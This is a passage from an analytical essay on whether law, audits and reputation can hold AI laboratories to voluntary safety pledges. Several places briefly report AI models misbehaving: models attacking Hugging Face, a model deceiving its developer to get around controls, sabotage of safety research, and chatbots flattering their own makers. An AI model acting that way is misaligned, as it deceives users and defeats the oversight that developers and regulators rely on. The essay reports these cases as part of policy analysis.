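| "We intend to spend 10% on safety research until 2031" | Safe if sincere, but false if managers have already decided to cut it |
| "We spent $200 million on safety research in 2028", when it spent $100 million | False, and actionable if investors cared and lost money |

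The laboratory's benchmark clause requires a statement like the third one every January. Dated reports make a shortfall visible, but they also turn a promise about the future into a series of claims about the past, each of which is either true or false.

Investors' losses depend on how the market reacts. If the laboratory is worth $200 billion and its shares fall 1% when an auditor exposes the false figure, shareholders lose $2 billion. Only those who bought between the false statement and its exposure can claim. If they hold 5% of the shares, they lose about $100 million. Most cases settle for much less than the investors lost. The shares might not fall at all, because the laboratory saved money by doing less research. By contrast, Massey's and Vale's investors lost money because people had died and the companies faced enormous costs.

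A company that sells shares to the public faces a stricter rule. If the registration statement for the sale contains a material falsehood, investors who bought those shares can recover their losses without proving the company knew it was false. That rule has applied to Anthropic since its sale in November 2026. The protection US law gives to sincere forecasts by listed companies doesn't cover a first public sale.

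### Negligence and common practice

A person injured by an AI system can sue for negligence whether or not the company made a false statement. She must show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her injury. The usual remedy is damages.

Voluntary commitments can influence what the law treats as reasonable care, because judges and juries often look at what similar companies do. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes how a practice that begins as a pledge can spread until experts regard it as normal, and a company that omits it may then look careless. This can affect companies that never made the pledge. If every other large developer tests its models for hacking ability before release, a developer that skips the test can't defend itself in court merely by saying it signed nothing.

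Common practice is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because their crews had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company can therefore be negligent even if its rivals are just as lax.

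A company's own policy has a less certain effect. Many American courts let a jury hear that a company broke its internal rules, but don't treat the breach as proof of negligence. Treating it as proof would make a company with high standards easier to sue than one with none.

Negligence law is a poor way to enforce the laboratory's spending pledge. No one can sue until someone is hurt, and the victim would have to show that the skipped research would probably have prevented her injury. Negligence law works better for pledges about conduct, because a missing test or safeguard is easier to connect to a particular accident.

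### California's SB 53

A legislature can avoid most of these difficulties by requiring companies to follow their own published policies. California did this with SB 53, which has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties and must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

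The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about the company's compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Certain employees who report catastrophic risks can sue if the company retaliates, which should make some breaches easier to detect.

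The first public accusation came within six weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classed it as "High" risk for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

OpenAI argued in its defence that its wording was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to a model that could also work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested that this model could not, although it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

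The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty or lawsuit over the release is publicly known. OpenAI wrote the disputed rule and then interpreted it in the report it published with the model. Courts often read an unclear contract against the side that drafted it. If they read safety frameworks the same way, companies would have a reason to clear up ambiguities before releasing a model.

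SB 53 also enforces only the current version of a company's framework. The company can change it if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not stop a company from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February. The law also may not fully cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to expand the law, partly by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing for signs that they might break into other organisations' systems.

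If the laboratory wrote its 10% pledge into its framework, skipping a year would break the law. But the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, half a percent of the $200 million the laboratory would save by skipping. Given the auditor's 80% chance of detecting the breach, fines alone would deter the laboratory only if the skipped year counted as at least 250 separate violations.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

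New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but the attorney general still depends largely on the company's own account, a whistleblower or an accident to find out about a breach. This is the main weakness of both laws, and Illinois's SB 315 would address it with audits from 2028.

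Congress could override all these state laws. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) lists three federal attempts to block state regulation of AI, all of which California opposed.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, follow it, and send the European Commission a report on each model it covers.

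Companies that do not sign the code must still obey the Act, so Meta, which did not sign, has to show that it complies in some other way. If a signatory ignores the code, the Commission can investigate whether it has also broken the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order companies to withdraw them from the market and impose fines.

| | California | New York | European Union |
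|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

Of these penalties, only the European one is large enough to outweigh what a company saves by neglecting safety. With revenue of $20 billion, the laboratory could owe $600 million, three times what it would save by skipping a year of safety spending. A one-in-three chance of the full fine would make skipping unprofitable. But the Act sets no level of safety spending. The code calls for signatories to provide appropriate resources, including computing power, for managing severe risks, and the laboratory could argue that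 5% of its research compute was appropriate.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A company's lawyers can reduce all of these risks by advising it to promise less or to use vaguer language. The Hewlett-Packard ruling gives them a reason to do so, because the investors lost over how general the company's code was.

There is some evidence that companies are more guarded about voluntary commitments when their statements carry legal risk. Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic can now more easily argue that the state can enforce only the framework, though a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk would be illegal in either document or anywhere else. Its filing for the share sale, where any falsehood could lead to a lawsuit, described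 the founders' pledges to give away most of their shares as revocable. On climate, the consultancy South Pole surveyed about 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that nearly a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them. Fear of lawsuits is one possible reason, but companies also worry about criticism in the press.

None of this shows how much safety work was lost. Companies can have legitimate reasons to keep separate documents, since a state law and a company's own policy may cover different risks. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but it gave reasons other than the law. Losing a promise also matters less if the company would have broken it. The greater loss comes from companies that would have kept most of an ambitious pledge but now publish a weaker one or none.

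A statutory minimum answers part of the objection because it removes the choice to stay silent. A large developer in California has to publish its risk thresholds, safeguards, security practices and use of outside assessors, but it decides what to write under each heading. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Nolan that complying with the law amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

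Regulators would have to set some of the content themselves to prevent vague frameworks. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, proposes common risk levels, each defined by examples of what a model can do and tied to required safeguards. He compares this to stress tests of whether banks could survive a crisis. Before 2008, American banks invented their own scenarios, and under a 2010 law the Federal Reserve began to supply them. Banks could still use their own models to estimate their losses, but they could no longer choose an easy test. Setting common standards is harder for AI because regulators know less about dangerous capabilities than about recessions, and a badly chosen threshold would bind every company.

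### A public-statement clause for the laboratory

The laboratory can choose to give deception law more to work with. It could add this to its agreement with the university centre:

> By 31 January each year, the Laboratory's chief executive will sign and publish a statement of the Laboratory's spending on safety research in the previous year, both as an amount and as a percentage of its research-compute budget. The Laboratory will include the pledge in the safety framework it publishes under California law, and will include the latest statement in any document offering its shares. It will correct any public statement about its safety research within ten days of learning that the statement is wrong. If the Laboratory weakens or ends the pledge, it will announce this wherever it announced the pledge.

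Signing gives the chief executive a reason to check the figure, since Florida is trying to hold Altman personally liable for OpenAI's statements. SB 53 covers the pledge if it is in the laboratory's framework, and investors could bring claims against the laboratory over a yearly figure published in share documents.

The clause is most useful against padding. With the auditor in place, deterring $100 million of padding requires a possible loss of $125 million. At California's maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, that would take 50,000 violations. A laboratory with a popular chatbot could have misled that many Californian customers, but a judge could count far fewer violations or impose less than the maximum for each. If the laboratory skips the research and publishes the true figure, it has deceived nobody and faces at most a small fine under SB 53, in addition to what it owes the centre.

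## What reputation can and cannot enforce

Deception law can't stop a laboratory from openly dropping its pledge, and most real pledges have no deposit, lender or enforcer. Those pledges depend on R, the trust a company loses when people see it break its word. Economists have worked out what R consists of and how large it must be to make a company keep a promise without other enforcement.

### When a promise enforces itself

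Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied agreements that no court, auditor or other outsider enforces. Each side stays in such an agreement until the gain from stopping today exceeds what it expects to gain by continuing, with later gains discounted.

For the laboratory, let V be the yearly value of being trusted, minus the cost of keeping the pledge. Let d be the weight that managers give to next year's money. At d = 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. If the laboratory skips one year and everybody finds out, it saves G now and loses V in every later year. Today's value of those losses is dV + d²V + d³V and so on, which adds up to dV/(1 − d). The pledge holds if

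G ≤ dV/(1 − d).

At d = 0.9 the right-hand side is nine times V, so if G is $200 million, V must be at least about $22 million. V is what remains after the laboratory pays $200 million for the year's research, so trust has to bring in about $222 million a year through extra sales, easier recruitment and friendlier regulators. If it brings in less than $200 million, the laboratory is better off without the pledge, however patient its managers are.

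With an 80% chance of detection, the $222 million rises to about $228 million. The contract with the university centre makes a much bigger difference, because with the auditor in place and compute owed for any shortfall, lost trust has to provide only $50 million of deterrence. The laboratory would also still owe the research in later years, so losing its reputation would save it nothing. If the damage to its reputation lasted indefinitely, trust worth about $5.6 million a year would be enough.

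Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, applied similar reasoning to product quality. They assumed that when a company cheats, customers immediately tell one another and never buy from it again. Even then, a company in a perfectly competitive market would cheat, because it earns nothing above its costs and so has no future profit to lose. To prevent this, customers have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". If they are right, a price war would weaken AI laboratories' safety pledges even if customers cared just as much about safety.

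Money spent on a brand also helps hold a company to its commitments, because the company can't recover that money by selling a brand it has ruined. But this works only if people know which company to blame. If one careless company's accident turned the public against AI in general, careful companies would lose trust too, and the careless one would bear only part of the damage.

### The last year of a five-year pledge

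The formula assumes that the pledge goes on for ever, but the laboratory's ends in 2031. If a breach costs it trust only until then, the loss shrinks every year:

| Year skipped | Later years at stake | V needed | Yearly value of trust needed, before the pledge's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 | $65 million | $265 million |
| 2028 | 3 | $82 million | $282 million |
| 2029 | 2 | $117 million | $317 million |
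| 2030 | 1 | $222 million | $422 million |
| 2031 | 0 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Even this is optimistic. Customers who expect the laboratory to cheat in 2031, the pledge's last year, won't pay extra for its promise that year. That could remove the laboratory's reason to keep the promise in 2030, and so on back to the first year, as with the agreement between the two rival laboratories.

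Klein and Leffler point out that the unravelling depends on everyone knowing the final date. A promise can survive if people know only that it will end some day. If the pledge has a 90% chance each year of continuing into the next, the weight on next year falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and trust has to be worth about $247 million a year. That is more than the $222 million required when the pledge is certain to continue, but far less than the table requires for 2030.

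The laboratory could create this uncertainty by renewing the pledge long before it runs out:

> On 1 January of each year, starting in 2028, this pledge extends by one year on the same terms, unless the Laboratory has published notice by the previous 30 September that it will not extend it. After such a notice, the pledge runs to its existing end date. The deposit stays in place until the auditor has certified the final year.

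If the laboratory gives notice in September 2028, the pledge still runs to the end of 2032. The end-date problem returns once notice is given, and the deposit must provide most of the incentive to comply in the remaining years. The finance department may object that the laboratory will always owe about $1 billion of future research. A cheaper version would set one renewal decision for 2029, when two years remain.

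A fixed end date also matters less to a company that plans to make other promises. If breaking the pledge in 2031 would make customers doubt what the company tells them about their data in 2032, the company still has a reason to keep it.

### What happened to the emissions targets for 2020

Reputational enforcement assumes that somebody notices the breach and cares. Hardly anyone did when companies missed their climate targets. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. Each target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either the company's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought.

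| Result | Companies | Issued a press release about it | Received media coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Missed it | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

Finnair was one of the companies that stopped reporting. In 2020, its financial statements didn't mention the old target, and the airline had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

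Some of the 320 companies whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones, and the 320 as a group cut emissions about as much as the companies that met their targets. But of the companies whose disclosed emissions let Jiang and colleagues work out the result, 63% would have missed their targets. If that share holds for all 320, about 200 companies dropped a target they were going to miss, more than twice the number that reported a miss. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the dropped targets disappeared in 2020.

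Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals after companies missed their targets. With only 88 such companies, the study could have failed to detect a modest effect. Companies had already benefited when they announced the targets, because media coverage and environmental ratings became measurably more favourable.

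FedEx and Kraft Heinz were exceptions. After news headlines reported their missed targets, their shares did 4.2% and 5.8% worse than expected over roughly two weeks, and shareholders at both companies made environmental proposals the next year. Two cases are weak evidence, because other news could have moved the shares. All three companies that received coverage, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had admitted the failure in their own reports, which is how reporters learned of it. Only about a third of the companies that missed their targets admitted it. This should worry anyone relying on reputation, because companies that disclosed a miss took a greater risk than those that didn't.

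The laboratory's report is due every 31 January, so outsiders would notice if it didn't appear. Press attention might also help. Companies in countries with a freer press missed or dropped their targets less often, though those countries differ in many other ways.

### How the banks left together

Banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched in 2021 under a UN programme, promised to steer their lending towards net-zero emissions by 2050. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak and began losing them after Donald Trump won the presidential election in late 2024, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The banks also feared antitrust lawsuits, as Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) explains. The exits began in the United States and spread to Canada and beyond.

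The alliance tried to keep its remaining members by asking less of them. In April 2025 it issued more flexible guidance, and in August it asked them to vote on its future, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). The alliance closed on 3 October.

A large bank that left alone would have stood out. When the others left too, critics had no single target, and unhappy customers in the United States had no big American bank still in the group to switch to. The threat of lawsuits also made membership riskier, so the banks left partly because circumstances changed, not only because reputation failed to hold them.

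Some banks left the alliance but kept their own climate targets. Wells Fargo dropped its goals for 2030 and 2050, but the other five major American banks still had theirs in early 2025, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. The Sierra Club is a campaign group and considers those targets too weak. Singapore's three largest banks also kept their plans after the alliance closed. A bank's own target may be harder to abandon than a membership, because the antitrust threat gives the bank an excuse only for leaving the group.

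### Who could punish an AI company

Employees have the most leverage over an AI company because it can't easily replace them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts how Google's staff protested in 2018 against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google then let the contract lapse and published principles against designing AI for weapons. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 case in which an activist went on hunger strike for 30 days to demand that Anthropic pause its development of advanced AI. Anthropic is not reported to have talked to him.

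Staff can also use their leverage against caution. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, partly out of fear that he was moving too fast, employees threatened to leave in large numbers and the board rehired him within days. An exodus could have destroyed the company, according to *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about* (Eadicicco and Goldman, 2026).

In 2026, safety staff mostly protested by leaving one at a time. In February, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, and Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned that it was hard to let values govern actions, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. David Robinson left OpenAI that autumn and called its safety culture broken. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) reports that he thought he should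 have stayed to fight for change, but had found this nearly impossible at the company's pace.

Public resignations can help outsiders detect a breach, but they also remove the people most likely to object to the next one. Employees who stay and object may not change anything. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring those models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to keep the release on schedule, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes such concerns seriously. Laboratories don't publish how many recruits they lose after episodes like this, so outsiders can't measure the effect on recruitment.

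Customers' reactions are easier to measure. On 27 February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, and the next day OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that American users uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 37% and then 51%, and on 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's in the United States for the first time.

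The lasting effect is much less clear. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's. ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year before the boycott, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Among Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025, YipitData found that 80.4% of those who did not also pay for Claude were still subscribers by June, compared with 72.5% of those who did. Without figures for an ordinary six months, nobody can tell how many of the subscribers who left did so because of the Pentagon deal.

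Those customers were also reacting to a military contract rather than a broken safety pledge. Three days before it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic had given up its promise to pause, yet its app still had the best week in its history. This was probably because most people had heard about the Pentagon and few had heard about the policy change. Some customers may have objected to the change, but the surge would have hidden them.

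Customers who ask a chatbot about its maker may also get a flattering account. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI and xAI tended to describe their own companies' controversies more favourably than other companies'. The evidence for this bias is strong, but it doesn't show how many customers the bias misleads.

Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic either. It raised money at a valuation of $380 billion twelve days before it dropped the promise, and at $965 billion in May, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It went public in November at about $1.5 trillion. This doesn't show that investors liked the change, because the business was growing very fast and they may not have considered the policy. Anthropic's shares weren't publicly traded in February, so researchers can't compare share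 prices just before and after the announcement, as they could if it weakened another pledge now.

Insurers could charge a careless company more, but their terms are mostly private, so outsiders might not notice if they did. A broken promise also matters to an insurer only if it makes accidents, and therefore claims, more likely. Strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, would give insurers more reason to check on developers. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might not work and could hold back open-source AI.

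Governments can reward a company for breaking its word. In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use or lose a $200 million contract and be blacklisted. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) explains that the blacklisting would also have barred government contractors from working with Anthropic, which put far more than $200 million at stake. In the incentive condition, a threat like this raises G, the gain from breaking the promise. Anthropic refused anyway. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, writes that a federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August, though the article comes from a small news site and gives few details.

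Resisting a government can benefit a company in the long run. Eadicicco and Goldman recall that Apple drew heavy criticism, including from Trump, when it refused to help investigators unlock a gunman's iPhone after the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. Privacy later became a central part of Apple's brand. A company with a funding round next month might not be able to wait that long.

### Whether rivals copy the pledge or the retreat

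Some people think public commitments work even without punishment, because they attract staff who care about safety and put pressure on rivals to match them. There is some evidence for both effects. Former OpenAI researchers concerned about its governance founded Anthropic, so laboratories do compete for such people. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, but the Seoul summit had also asked for frameworks, so imitation explains only part of the increase. Altman's promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators is a clearer example of imitation, though OpenAI's terms turned out to be narrower.

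*Pathways to AGI* takes Claude's rise in downloads during the Pentagon dispute as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be aligned. One week of downloads during a national news story is thin evidence for that, but it does show that a company can gain customers by refusing something a rival accepts, if the refusal is widely publicized.

Companies also copy each other's retreats. Savine argues in the blog post *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects* that Anthropic was the last major laboratory to retreat. In February 2025, by Savine's account, Google DeepMind made any pause depend on the rest of the industry, and OpenAI added its clause on rivals that April. Anthropic followed ten months later and also cited its rivals, and each exception made the next one easier to defend.

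The two views are compatible because some pledges demand more of a company than others. Companies copied each other in publishing frameworks, which is easy to do and easy for outsiders to see. They backed away from pledges to pause, which could make a company lose its lead. Reputation can plausibly hold a company to a promise like publishing a framework, but there is little evidence that it can hold a company to a pause pledge after rivals have abandoned theirs.

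The laboratory could face the same problem over its spending. Suppose that trust is worth $300 million a year while its rivals keep similar pledges, because customers who care about safety could switch to a rival. V is then $100 million, and a breach that everyone sees costs $900 million in today's money, far more than the $200 million it saves. If the rivals abandon their pledges, those customers have no safer rival to switch to, and trust might be worth only $100 million a year. The laboratory would then drop its pledge too, because the research costs twice that amount.

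The laboratory might instead win over its rivals' disappointed customers. Trust could then be worth $400 million, and holding out would be profitable. The laboratory can't know in 2027 which will happen. If it wants the research to continue either way, it should pay the deposit while its rivals are still keeping their pledges, because it may no longer want to once they stop.
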